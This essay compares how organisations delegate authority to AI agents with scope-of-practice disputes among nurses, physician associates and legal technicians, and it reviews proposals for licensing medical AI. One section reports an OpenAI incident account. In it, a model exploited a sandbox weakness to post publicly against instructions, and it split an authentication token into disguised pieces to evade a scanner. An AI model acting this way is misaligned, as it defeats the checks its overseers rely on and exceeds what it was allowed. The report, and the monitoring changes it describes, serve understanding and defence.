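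Park (2026) points out in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI vendor can also hold some of the control while its customer holds the responsibility. An AI system that chooses which options to present and how to frame them can gain real authority, even though a manager keeps the sign-off and the responsibility. The vendor's training limits what the system will recommend, and the customer cannot change that training.

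Park tested this with OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training and one from after. In alignment training, a vendor adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Across 20 business scenarios, the aligned Llama was much less able than the earlier version to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason. GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the aligned Llama, or more so. The comparison between the two Llamas is good evidence that alignment training caused Llama's rigidity. But Park measured what the systems recommended, not whether managers followed the recommendations, so the experiments do not show how much real authority the systems gained.

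**How fast rivals move.** Aghion and Tirole's treatment of urgency includes competition directly. A project earns money until time T, when a better substitute reaches the market, and it earns nothing while the supervisor is still investigating. If we ignore interest, the supervisor does best to approve without any check when

α/(1 − α) ≥ *h*T,

where *h* is the rate at which the supervisor learns about the projects at the start of an investigation. With α at 0.7 and *h* at 5 per cent an hour, the limit is about 47 hours. If rivals shorten the useful life of the work from 60 hours to 40, the supervisor goes from some checking to none, although the agent is no more trustworthy than before. With α at 0.9, the limit is 180 hours, so a more trusted agent loses its checks under much weaker competition.

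The formula again leaves out accidents, treating a bad proposal only as a less profitable one, so it overstates how readily a careful firm would skip checks on dangerous work. Firms also sometimes hold back despite competition, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers could measure competitive pressure by tracking whether firms in one industry relax their approval rules soon after a competitor speeds up.

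Vendors gain when their agents finish tasks while the customer is away, whereas an agent that waits for approval looks slow. Vendors also choose the defaults, so they can widen an agent's authority in firms that never discussed it. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default for Claude Code. The business customers who produced more pull requests with auto mode may already have been busier or more skilled, and the number of pull requests does not measure the quality of the code.

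Vendors have reasons to limit their agents' authority as well as to expand it. They lose customers if their agents cause expensive accidents, and Park's results show that vendors build in limits that some customers would rather remove.

### How OpenAI withdrew access and restored it

Organisations also take authority back. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The company allowed limited use of it under monitoring and soon saw behaviour that its tests had missed.

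In one case, the model was looking for a faster way to train a small language model on a public benchmark. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then made the submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

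In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked its command for containing an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

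- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, since forgetting them had been part of the problem.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and more control over it.

The monitor addresses a weakness of approving actions one at a time. Each half of a split token may look harmless, while the sequence of actions clearly serves a purpose the supervisor would refuse. But the user can tell the model to continue after an alert, so a user who has stopped reading alerts could still let the sequence through.

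OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out. The post gives no numbers for the test, and OpenAI notes that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The company restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

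OpenAI says it was able to withdraw the model because use was limited and monitored. Monitoring revealed the incidents, and limited use meant that a pause disrupted relatively little. The company also controlled access to the model, so it did not need anyone else's agreement. Because the model was for internal use, no outside customers had built their businesses on it.

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which an agent starts work without approval and the supervisor can stop it later at a cost. Suppose that stopping a project costs 50. The supervisor will stop it to avoid a loss of 100 but not a loss of 20. If the organisation comes to depend on the agent and the cost of stopping rises to 120, the supervisor will not stop the project in either case, despite keeping the formal right to do so. Authority that was easy to withdraw in a trial may therefore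 become permanent in practice after a wide release.

A firm can keep this cost down by maintaining a usable alternative to the AI. Dixon (2026) proposes in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* that a firm combine the AI's recommendation with one from an independently checked process, and give the AI less weight when the evidence about it worsens. If the AI recommends an investment of 80 and the other process recommends 40, a weight of one-quarter on the AI gives 50, and a weight of zero gives 40. A firm that has dismissed the staff who ran the other process has no other recommendation to use when it sets the AI's weight to zero.

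Withdrawing an AI system also cannot always undo what it has already done, even when a fallback is available. Pausing the model prevented further incidents, but other participants had already read its public submission. Although OpenAI quickly closed the submission, six later record-setting entries cited it.

When the model returned, the pressure to reduce supervision returned too. OpenAI describes its first safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has kept adjusting them to cut unnecessary interruptions without weakening them.

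## How supervised professions gained or lost independence, and what followed

Human professions were arguing over who may act without asking long before companies had AI agents to supervise. A profession's scope of practice is the legal list of what its members may do, and under whose supervision. Required supervision uses somebody's time or money, and people have campaigned both to loosen such rules and to tighten them. Three cases ended differently:

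- American nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate training who diagnose and prescribe, have won the right to work without a supervising doctor in more than half the states.
- Physician associates in England, who assess and treat patients under a doctor, lost part of their role after a government-commissioned review by Gillian Leng in 2025.
- Limited licence legal technicians in Washington State, who advise on family law without being lawyers, gained a licence in 2012. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2020 to close it to new entrants.

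| | Nurse practitioners | Physician associates | Legal technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the supervision cost | Nurses, their employers and doctors | Mostly supervising doctors, in time | Trainees and the lawyers who supervised them |
| Who pressed for change | Nursing bodies, some employers and politicians | Doctors and bereaved families, who wanted a narrower role | The state Supreme Court, which wanted cheaper legal help |
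| Who resisted | Medical associations | The associates' own union | Leaders of the state bar association |
| What evidence counted | Shortages, prices and studies of patients | Individual deaths and doctors' accounts | Unmet need at first, then low numbers and expense |

### Nurse practitioners in the United States

Waxman and Dechene (2024), in *Expanding the Scope of Practice for Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*, trace the profession to the 1960s, when new programmes trained nurses to relieve a shortage of doctors in rural and underserved areas. Each state decides how much these nurses may do alone. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) is their largest membership body, and AANP's *State Practice Environment* (2026) sorts the states into three groups:

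- *Full practice*: every nurse practitioner may diagnose, treat and prescribe under the authority of the state nursing board alone.
- *Reduced practice*: the law requires a career-long agreement with another health provider, or limits where the nurse may do some of the work.
- *Restricted practice*: the law requires career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider.

In 1998, only eight states and Washington DC gave nurse practitioners full practice authority, according to the American Academy of PAs' *PAs Face New Obstacles in a Changing Market* (2017). Becker's Physician Leadership's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) uses data from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners to list 27 states and Washington DC with full practice authority, 12 states with reduced authority and 11 with restricted authority.

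Pacific Legal Foundation's *Removing collaborative practice agreements boosts healthcare access* uses a looser definition and reaches a higher count of 35 states that allow independence or a gradual transition to it. New Jersey's 2026 law covers only experienced nurses in primary and behavioural care, so AANP still lists the state as reduced practice. AANP also listed Wisconsin as reduced practice in July, but a law in force since 1 September lets nurses practise independently after a long supervised period.

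### What nurses pay for supervision

In most other states, a nurse practitioner needs a collaborative practice agreement, a contract with a doctor that sets out what the nurse may do and how the doctor will check it. For *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, Martin and Alexander surveyed 8,701 advanced practice nurses (a category that includes nurse practitioners, midwives and nurse anaesthetists) in 29 states in late 2017.

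One in five nurses said that they or their employer paid a doctor for the agreement. Among nurses who paid out of their own pockets, the median fee was $650 to set up an agreement and $500 a month to keep it. The highest monthly fee was $4,167, or about $50,000 a year. For a nurse who sees eight patients a day, 230 days a year, the median monthly fee adds just over $3 to each visit and the highest adds about $27. A nurse in a quiet rural clinic with half as many patients would pay twice as much per visit.

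Only 263 nurses, about 4 per cent of those who answered, reported personally paying to maintain an agreement. The fees fall mainly on nurses who try to work apart from doctors. In practices run by nurses, 54 per cent reported a fee, compared with 10 per cent in practices run by doctors. The supervision they paid for was often limited. Only half of all respondents met their supervising doctor in person at least once a month, and 57 per cent said the doctor reviewed patient records. These are nurses' own reports, and the national council of nursing boards, which designed the survey, recommends full practice authority.

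Missouri's rules add other burdens. A doctor may supervise at most six advanced practice nurses and must be within 75 miles of them, according to KBIA's *Restrictions drive Missouri nurse practitioners to neighboring states* (2026). Every 14 days, the doctor must review 10 per cent of the nurse's patient charts and 20 per cent of prescriptions for controlled drugs. One psychiatric nurse resigned over the rules, and her clinic, one of two serving a radius of about 100 miles, closed. Another nurse waited four months to start a job while her hospital looked for a supervisor. A clinic owner who paid doctors about $26,000 in 2025 stopped opening sites in Missouri and expanded in states without the requirement.

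KBIA interviewed nurses who had left Missouri or worked across its borders, so their experiences may not be typical. Nearly two-thirds of the state's advanced practice nurses work for large hospital systems, and most never face these obstacles.

Doctors bear some of the burden too. In its guidance *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, the American Academy of Family Physicians expects a supervising doctor to review the nurse's work continually and be available whenever the nurse is seeing patients. Where the law requires it, the doctor also keeps ultimate responsibility for the care. But some doctors gain financially. A Missouri doctor paid the median fee by each of six nurses would receive $36,000 a year.

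### *Sermchief v. Gonzales*

Missouri's dispute over nurses' independence dates to 1975, when its legislature rewrote the nursing law, dropped the requirement for direct supervision by a doctor and gave nursing an open-ended definition. The Missouri Attorney General's *Opinion No. 32-80* (1980) nevertheless concluded that nurses had no authority to diagnose and treat illness under general rather than direct supervision.

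Two nurses at a family-planning agency were doing something close to that. They examined patients, ran tests and supplied contraceptives under standing orders, written instructions that the agency's doctors had signed in advance. If a nurse found a condition on the doctors' list of warning signs, she referred the patient to a doctor. The state's medical licensing board threatened to act against the nurses for practising medicine without a licence, and against the doctors for helping them. The two nurses and five of the doctors went to court before the board acted.

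The board disputed only the nurses' legal right to do the work. It did not claim that they had injured anyone or lacked skill. In *Sermchief v. Gonzales* (1983), the Supreme Court of Missouri sided with the nurses, reasoning that the legislature had meant to let nursing take on new functions. The court declined to draw what it called the "thin and elusive line" between medicine and nursing because it feared a flood of malpractice suits. *Court Upholds Expanded Practice Roles for Nurses* (2021) describes the case as the first reported judicial interpretation of modern nursing practice acts.

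The ruling widened the nurses' scope of practice without making them independent. Under the ruling, a nurse made a "nursing diagnosis" when she looked for symptoms that doctors had listed and gave the treatment they had chosen for those symptoms. She still had to refer patients whose conditions fell outside the doctors' standing orders. The arrangement reduced the work of supervision because a doctor wrote one set of instructions instead of approving each treatment.

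Missouri later set detailed rules for such arrangements. According to LSU Law, a legal reference site at Louisiana State University, three state boards negotiated for three years before the rules took effect in 1996. The rules protected nurses from working with inadequate medical backup and doctors from having to supervise too many nurses. More than 40 years after the ruling, nurse practitioners in Missouri still need an agreement with a doctor. Several bills in the 2026 session proposed to relax or abolish this requirement, but KBIA reported that their supporters thought they were unlikely to pass.

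### Nursing bodies and the American Medical Association

AANP argues that full practice authority brings more care to places that lack it, at no added cost. AANP's *CMS Rural Health Awards Highlight the Need to Support Rural Health Care* (2026) reports that Arizona's nurse practitioner workforce doubled in the years after its law changed, and grew by 70 per cent in rural areas. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants a doctor to lead every care team. *What doctors wish patients knew about scope of practice* (Berg, 2023) quotes an AMA member who points out that Mississippi, which does not grant full practice authority, has one of the country's highest concentrations of nurse practitioners.

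Neither example settles the argument. Arizona's numbers might have grown under the old law, as they did in other states, and Mississippi might have had still more nurses, or had them in more remote places, under a looser law. A useful comparison has to cover many states before and after their laws changed.

The AMA's other objection is that expansion has no clear stopping point. Scott Ferguson, one of its trustees, told Berg that professions return to legislatures year after year for "a little bit more". He gave the example of optometrists, who first asked to remove foreign bodies from the eye, then to prescribe or inject medicines, and then to operate with lasers. This pattern does occur, but each request could still be justified by its own evidence.

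Workforce shortages have often given nurses a chance to gain independence. New Jersey suspended its supervision requirement for some advanced practice nurses during the pandemic emergency that began in 2020. The governor later made the change permanent for certain nurses, citing workforce shortages and consumers' bills, according to WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Signs Legislation Eliminating Practice Restrictions for Most Advanced Practice Nurses* (2026). By then, many nurses had worked independently for years, so restoring the old rule would have disrupted existing care. The federal government also awarded extra money from a $50 billion rural health programme to states with full practice authority, which gives other states a financial reason to change their laws.

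### Independence in law and at work

A change in the law doesn't always end supervision. Eleven of the 27 full-practice states require nurse practitioners to work under an agreement for a set period before they may practise alone. AANP's *Full Practice Authority and Time-in-Practice Requirements* (2025) used surveys of 7,251 full-time nurse practitioners in full-practice states to measure how many still had agreements with a doctor or other provider.

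| Time since the state adopted full practice authority | Share with an agreement, no supervised period required | Share with an agreement, supervised period required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 years | 54.7% | 61.0% |
| 6 to 10 years | 34.7% | 49.0% |
| More than 10 years | 31.3% | 43.3% |

Almost a third of nurses in the less restrictive states still had an agreement more than a decade after the law stopped requiring one. In states with no supervised period, 80 per cent of nurses questioned about their agreements said their employer required one, and only 8.5 per cent cited state law. Hospitals were more likely than private offices to keep agreements. The figures compare different states at different times, so they don't show how any one employer changed its rules.

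At work, many nurses could not use the formal authority that the legislature had granted them. Their employers may have had good reasons, such as insurance or a high share of difficult cases, or they may never have reviewed an old policy.

### Physician associates in England

Physician associates in England have never been independent. They must work under a doctor and cannot prescribe. They usually have a science degree and a two-year postgraduate qualification. The National Health Service took them on to relieve pressure on medical staff, and its 2023 workforce plan aimed for 10,000 by 2036–37, about three times as many as in 2023.

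Supervising associates took doctors' time, which employers did not always set aside. In general practice, a national scheme reimbursed the associate's salary, but the practice still had to find the hours to supervise the associate well. A busy practice therefore had a reason to check the associate's work less.

Many doctors responded by campaigning to narrow the role. They argued that associates were seeing patients who needed a doctor, and some resented that new associates had higher basic pay than first-year doctors. Emily Chesterton, 30, died in 2022 after an associate at her general practice twice failed to recognise a blood clot, and her death became central to the campaign. Her family said she had believed she was seeing a doctor. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, called for strict limits, and in 2024 the council of the Royal College of General Practitioners voted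 to oppose any role for associates in general practice.

The Leng Review, published in July 2025, found the research on associates' safety and effectiveness limited and mixed. Leng concluded that it justified neither abolishing the role nor leaving it alone. Her recommendations included:

- changing the title to "physician assistant";
- stopping assistants from seeing patients whom nobody has yet diagnosed or sorted by need, except under national protocols;
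- requiring two years in a hospital before a newly qualified assistant moves to general practice;
- giving each assistant a named supervising doctor.

The government accepted the recommendations despite objections from the associates' union. Because there was so little good research, individual deaths and doctors' accounts had a large influence. A single death can show that an arrangement is dangerous, but not whether associates make more mistakes than doctors would with the same patients.

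In this case, the burden of supervision tempted individual practices to supervise less, but it also gave doctors as a group a grievance and a reason to demand tighter limits. They could press this demand effectively because they had a union, professional colleges and influence with ministers.

### Legal technicians in Washington State

Most poor people in Washington State with a civil legal problem dealt with it without a lawyer. In June 2012, the state's Supreme Court created a licence for people who could help them at a lower price, despite opposition from the state bar association's governors. Licence holders, called limited licence legal technicians, could open an office, explain family-law procedure and prepare documents for a divorce or custody case without a lawyer's supervision.

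Before they could be licensed, candidates had to take specialised courses, pass examinations and complete 3,000 hours of legal work under a lawyer, about a year and a half of full-time employment. Technicians therefore had to find a lawyer willing to supervise them and spend a good deal of time before they could earn anything from the licence. The court later cut the requirement to 1,500 hours.

In June 2020, with only a few dozen technicians licensed, the court voted to close the programme, citing its cost and the small number of people interested. Leaders of the bar association, which administered the programme, had complained that technicians' fees did not cover the expense. Technicians already licensed could continue, and candidates in training had a deadline to finish.

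The court did not base its decision on harm to clients. An early evaluation by Clarke and Sandefur in 2017 was broadly favourable, but it covered very few technicians because the first had qualified only in 2015. Numbers stayed small partly because of the entry requirements. A group of a few dozen also had little political weight and could not spread the fixed cost of courses, examinations and discipline over many members. Arizona approved a similar licence later in 2020, after Washington had decided to close its programme.

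### Professions competing for jurisdiction

The sociologist Andrew Abbott offered the best-known explanation of such disputes in *The System of Professions* (1988). He argued that professions compete for jurisdiction, or accepted control over a kind of work. In the workplace, before the public and in law, a profession claims that its knowledge qualifies it to diagnose a problem, reason about it and treat it. A dispute may end with one profession in full control, with the work divided, or with one group working under another. A gain for one profession also affects those doing neighbouring work.

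Abbott also observed that boundaries blur in busy workplaces, where subordinates learn much of their superiors' work by doing it. This fits the Missouri nurses, who were already examining patients and supplying contraceptives when the medical board objected. The court had to decide whether the law allowed a practice that had long been accepted in their workplace. It called their work "nursing diagnosis", which let the nurses act while doctors kept control of the knowledge in the standing orders.

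When one profession gains independence, it can affect neighbouring professions, as with American physician assistants. AAPA, an interest group for the assistants, reported in 2017 that 45 per cent of them had seen an employer hire a nurse practitioner instead because the law required assistants to be supervised. The figure rests on its members' impressions. Still, it is plausible that when nurse practitioners win independence, assistants become more expensive to employ by comparison and so have a stronger reason to seek independence themselves.

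Abbott's account fits the other two cases less well. The health service created most of the jobs for physician associates in England, who did not win their place by defeating doctors in an argument over knowledge. The government later limited what the associates could do. In Washington, lawyers had left much of the work undone, which should have made it easy for a new group to claim. The technicians gained the legal right to do it but could not secure their profession's future, because too few people entered and lawyers ran the licensing system.

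Professions are also less united than the theory can make them seem. Five doctors joined the Missouri nurses in court because their clinic depended on the nurses' work. Hospitals that employ nurse practitioners often keep agreements that nursing organizations want to abolish. Finally, a theory of who wins control does not predict what happens to patients afterwards.

### What happened to patients and prices

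The best-known trial of care by nurse practitioners took place in New York in the 1990s. Mundinger, Kane and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients without a regular doctor to a nurse practitioner or a doctor for primary care (*Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians*, 2000). The nurses had the same day-to-day responsibilities as the doctors. After six months, the two groups reported similar health, and patients with asthma or diabetes had similar test results. Among patients with high blood pressure, the lower (diastolic) reading averaged 82 in the nurses' group and 85 in the doctors', a small difference in the nurses' favour.

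Random assignment rules out healthier patients as the explanation for the nurses' results. But the trial involved only seven nurses and 17 doctors, and six months is too short to detect many consequences of a missed diagnosis. New York law still required nurse practitioners to have an agreement with a doctor. The trial therefore supports giving nurses wide responsibility in primary care more directly than it supports removing supervision.

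*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared states and years with different licensing laws, using data on wages, insurance claims and health. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child by 3 to 16 per cent. Where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, doctors earned more and nurse practitioners earned less. The study found no effect of stricter rules on infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

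The price result is good evidence that supervision rules make routine care more expensive. The infant mortality result is weaker evidence that the rules don't improve quality. Very few infant deaths depend on who carries out a routine check-up, so a nurse could miss quite a few minor problems without changing the death rate.

Alexander and Schnell (2019), in *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, compared changes in mental health across states between 1990 and 2014, as some states began allowing nurse practitioners to prescribe without a doctor's oversight. They found that independent prescribing improved self-reported mental health and reduced deaths related to mental illness, including suicides. The gains were concentrated in places with few psychiatrists and among groups that had received little care.

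That concentration supports their explanation that nurses treated people who would otherwise have gone without care. But states did not change their laws at random, and a state that relaxed its rules may also have been improving mental health care in other ways. The results also cover the whole population, so they cannot show whether an individual patient does better with an independent nurse than with a psychiatrist.

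*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) found a less favourable result in emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which treats American military veterans and gave nurse practitioners full practice authority in December 2016. The study covers 1.1 million visits. An earlier version had data on 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 doctors at 44 sites, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest*.

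Nobody assigned these patients at random, so Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same department at the same hour, day of the week, month and year, but with different numbers of nurses on duty. An arriving patient is more likely to see a nurse when more are on duty. If patients don't choose when to arrive according to the staff rota, differences in their results reflect who treated them. The patients' recorded characteristics were well balanced, which supports this assumption.

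On average, treatment by a nurse practitioner lengthened the visit by 11 per cent, raised the cost of emergency care by 7 per cent, and increased preventable hospital stays over the next 30 days by 20 per cent. Chan and Chen found no clear effect on deaths. Their estimate is compatible with a range from 3.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 1.1 more.

Nurse practitioners' lower pay did not make up for their extra use of resources. Chan and Chen estimate that giving them a quarter of patients added $197 million a year to spending other than wages. They earned half as much as doctors, which saved about $68 million, so the net cost was $129 million. If they treated only the least complex quarter of cases, the net cost would be about a fifth of that.

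The AMA publicised these results in *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. According to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*, the president of the Emergency Nurses Association objected to the study's method in 2022 and said it played down what nurses contribute.

A more basic limit is that Chan and Chen had no group of supervised nurses. They compared doctors with nurses who all had full practice authority, so the study doesn't measure the benefit of having a doctor supervise a nurse. If a supervised nurse would have ordered the same scans and made the same decisions, restoring supervision would take up a doctor's time without helping the patient. The study does give a hospital good reason to care who treats a complex emergency.

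### Why the results differ

Chan and Chen's results are compatible with the New York trial's finding of little difference between nurse practitioners and doctors in primary care. Most patients in the trial needed routine or continuing care, while nurse practitioners in emergency departments treat some patients who have several illnesses and an undiagnosed urgent problem. Chan and Chen found smaller gaps between the two groups in length of visit, cost and hospital admission when patients had fewer other illnesses and less severe conditions.

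Hospitals also give nurses easier cases, which can make a simple comparison badly misleading. Suppose that nurses have 20 per cent more bad outcomes than doctors with both simple and complex patients:

| | Bad outcomes, simple cases | Bad outcomes, complex cases | Share of patients who are complex | Bad outcomes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.0% | 10.0% | 50% | 6.0% |
| Nurses | 2.4% | 12.0% | 10% | 3.4% |

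The nurses look much safer overall because they treat fewer complex patients. Similarly, when Chan and Chen simply compared nurses' patients with doctors' patients in the veterans' hospitals, the nurses' patients used fewer resources and had fewer preventable hospital stays. The comparison based on the rota reversed both results.

The effect of letting nurses practice independently also depends on what care patients would otherwise get. In an emergency department with both professions on duty, patients would see a doctor, but in a county without a psychiatrist, they might wait several months or get no treatment. Independent nurses could be somewhat worse than doctors at treating the same patient and still improve health across a state, because they reach people whom doctors do not.

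Researchers also choose different measures of success. Campaign for Action's *Recent Studies Demonstrate Important* (2019), a summary by a group that supports expansion, cites a study that found no difference in blood pressure or diabetes control between community clinics in the most and least restricted states. Both conditions have clear targets and familiar treatments. An AMA issue brief cites a study in which nurse practitioners and physician assistants prescribed antibiotics more often than doctors did. Chan and Chen found the same tendency among emergency nurses, who also ordered more scans and specialist consultations. Less confident clinicians might reasonably take these precautions, which a measure such as blood pressure would not detect.

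### What decided who became independent

Burdensome supervision gave people in all three professions a reason to challenge the rules but did not determine the result. Missouri has some of the most burdensome requirements for nurse practitioners and has kept them for decades. Nurses succeeded elsewhere because they had their own licensing boards, schools and national associations, because shortages made their case urgent, and because employers and politicians wanted cheaper care. Physician associates worked in a health service that was also short of doctors, but they were few and faced an organised medical profession. A court supported legal technicians until their small numbers made the programme hard to defend.

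The outcome studies suggest that regulators should grant independence by task as well as by profession. Nurse practitioners appear to do about as well as doctors in routine primary care, and looser rules can bring treatment to people who had none. In complex emergencies, the evidence suggests that doctors do better on average. The early history of midwifery also gives a reason to keep some controls. Chan and Chen cite two studies that found the first licensing laws for midwives, around 1900, substantially reduced deaths among mothers and infants.

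Some states try to manage the risk by requiring experience first. Wisconsin's new law requires a nurse to complete 3,840 hours of clinical nursing and another 3,840 hours of advanced practice with a doctor or dentist who is available and accepts responsibility, according to National Law Review's *Wisconsin's APRN Modernization Act* (2026). AANP maintains that there is no evidence for such requirements. But Chan and Chen offer some indirect support, since the gap between nurses and doctors narrowed on some measures among those who had treated more patients. They did not test whether the experience had to be supervised or how many hours would be enough.

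Rules for a whole profession also don't account for large differences between its members. Chan and Chen estimate that a randomly chosen emergency department nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen doctor in as many as 38 per cent of cases. The gap in annual medical spending between the top and bottom quarters of the same profession was about three times the average gap between the professions. Yet pay and the difficulty of assigned cases were only weakly related to individual performance. Hospitals relied on the professional title, which is easy to check, because they had no comparably simple way to identify the clinicians who could safely take harder cases alone.

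## Scope-of-practice rules and staged authority for AI systems

An AI system is easier to test than a clinician. A regulator can run it on thousands of past cases, compare its decisions with doctors', and repeat the test whenever the software changes. Several American proposals would give medical AI its own scope of practice based on such evidence. Utah has already begun to let AI systems renew and write prescriptions, with checks by doctors that are reduced in stages.

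### Oversight levels modelled on nursing law

In *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022) propose a plan based on the three kinds of state law for nurse practitioners. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would assign each autonomous product to one of three levels. The paper illustrates the difference between the lower two levels with a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics.

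| Level | Nursing rule it follows | What the doctor does | Ear-infection product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Full practice | No oversight | Prescribes alone, for approved uses and patients |
| Collaborative | Reduced practice | Writes a protocol, switches functions on or off, chooses how much to check | Doctor might review every tenth prescription, or every child's |
| Supervisory | Restricted practice | Reviews every decision before it takes effect | Doctor reviews every diagnosis and prescription |

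Products for non-serious conditions could work independently, those for serious conditions would need at least a collaborative protocol, and those for critical conditions would always need full supervision. Better evidence of performance would also justify less oversight. The supervising doctor would have to work at the practice, specialise in the relevant field and be trained to oversee the product. If complaints arose, a regulator could revoke the protocol and, if necessary, the doctor's right to supervise such products.

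Morrell and colleagues want a doctor involved because other monitoring is weak. They cite an FDA estimate that only 0.5 per cent of medical device incidents are reported. But their collaborative level lets the doctor decide how much to check, and they advise doctors to consider their own capacity. A busy doctor could reasonably check every hundredth prescription instead of every tenth, and the doctor's workload would then determine how much autonomy the product has.

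They also predict that independent AI would widen access and lower costs, as they believe independent nurses have done. The evidence on nurses differs greatly between routine care and complex emergencies, so it supports this prediction much better for some tasks than for others.

### Exams, a residency and a licence

A proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 follows a doctor's career more closely. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra would have an AI system pass "national board examinations" and then work under supervision in accredited health centres, as a new doctor does in a residency. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health-policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, the system's licence would list its functions, its patients and its degree of autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. The system would retake updated tests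 every year, and a board could put it on probation, require changes or revoke its licence.

The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when a system had a restricted licence or performed a high-risk function. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy in lower-risk work. The hospital would therefore have a reason to want a wider licence, while the developer would have a reason to hesitate before applying for one. That hesitation would be useful because the developer knows most about the system's faults.

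Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out a similar federal scheme in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI how it would work for primary care in a rural clinic. The system would have to match or beat the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take patients' histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after one or two years unless renewed.

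Bergman argues that AI that only assists doctors cannot close a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because the number of doctors still limits how many patients can be seen. If a consultation takes 15 minutes and checking the AI's version takes five, each doctor can at most triple their output. Only a system that works with little or no supervision avoids this limit, so on this argument the residency is worth its expense mainly because it leads to such a system.

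An examination may not test whether a system knows when to hand a case over, which is the skill that matters most once supervision ends. Medical examination questions usually supply the facts, so they rarely test whether a system notices that one is missing. Coding agents in HiL-Bench were often poor at this. The supervised period would therefore need to include cases outside the system's scope, to test whether it stops and hands them over.

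### The Cicero Institute's bill, step by step

The Cicero Institute, an American think tank, has turned the idea into a model bill for states, the *AI Clinical Services Act*, published in August 2026. The bill licenses companies rather than software. Class A licences cover services that a state regulates as medical practice, class B those with FDA clearance, and class C therapy or coaching without diagnosis. Each licence also has a level from L0 to L3. An L2 system treats patients while a human provider can intervene, and an L3 system works without human supervision of each case.

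Suppose a company wants to license the ear-infection product.

1. **Evidence.** The company receives a provisional L2 licence, normally for at least two years. The state's licensing director can cap the number of patients or require doctors to confirm a set number of decisions first.
2. **Threshold.** The director publishes benchmarks. The product must do at least as well as a reasonably careful human provider in the same field.
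3. **Widening.** The company submits its safety data and petitions to move from L2 to L3.
4. **Review.** The company reports serious incidents and near misses, and files a performance report every year.
5. **Withdrawal.** The director can suspend the licence if the data show "model drift", meaning that performance has worsened. The company can challenge this in court, and must already have a plan for transferring its patients' data within 72 hours.

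Staging depends on the limits in the first step, and the bill weakens some of them. The limits on patient numbers and location do not apply to consenting patients who have a doctor's referral and meet one of several conditions, such as having a terminal illness or living in an area short of health workers. These patients may gain the most from early access, but a fault could also harm them the most. And if the director misses the deadline for deciding on an application, the company automatically gets a temporary provisional licence once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements.

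The most unusual provision requires the director to win two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board before adopting a general rule that narrows what licensed AI may do or adds a significant barrier to entry. The director must also present substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that no milder rule would deal with it. Four seats go to clinicians, one to a member of the public and four to experts in fields such as health technology, engineering or patient safety. A restriction needs six votes, so the four experts could block one that everyone else supported. The director needs no such vote to widen the rules.

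The Cicero Institute defends the supermajority as protection against "professional turf wars". Medical associations have long resisted independent nurses, which gives this defence some support. But the rule also applies to restrictions that have nothing to do with doctors' incomes. If the director learned that a benchmark overlooked a dangerous kind of error, adopting a tougher one might require six votes, even though adopting a weaker one would require none. The director could still act against a single bad product, because suspending one company's licence does not require a vote.

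The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act*, an earlier version from January, gave licensing decisions to an independent board of eleven members. It capped provisional licences at two years, whereas the August version normally requires at least two. It also required companies to keep a record of every version of their algorithm, including its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The August version exempts components the company cannot inspect, such as another firm's language model. That model may make the most important judgments, so an investigator might be unable to reconstruct why a patient received a drug.

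The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act*. The draft would become the group's official policy only after members debated it and the board approved it. Penn LDI counted over 250 state bills on AI under consideration in 2026, and at least one bill in Congress that would license AI to prescribe.

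### Utah's pilots

Utah has gone further than any of these drafts by waiving existing rules. A 2024 law lets the state's AI office and its licensing division sign agreements with individual companies and suspend enforcement of specified regulations, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

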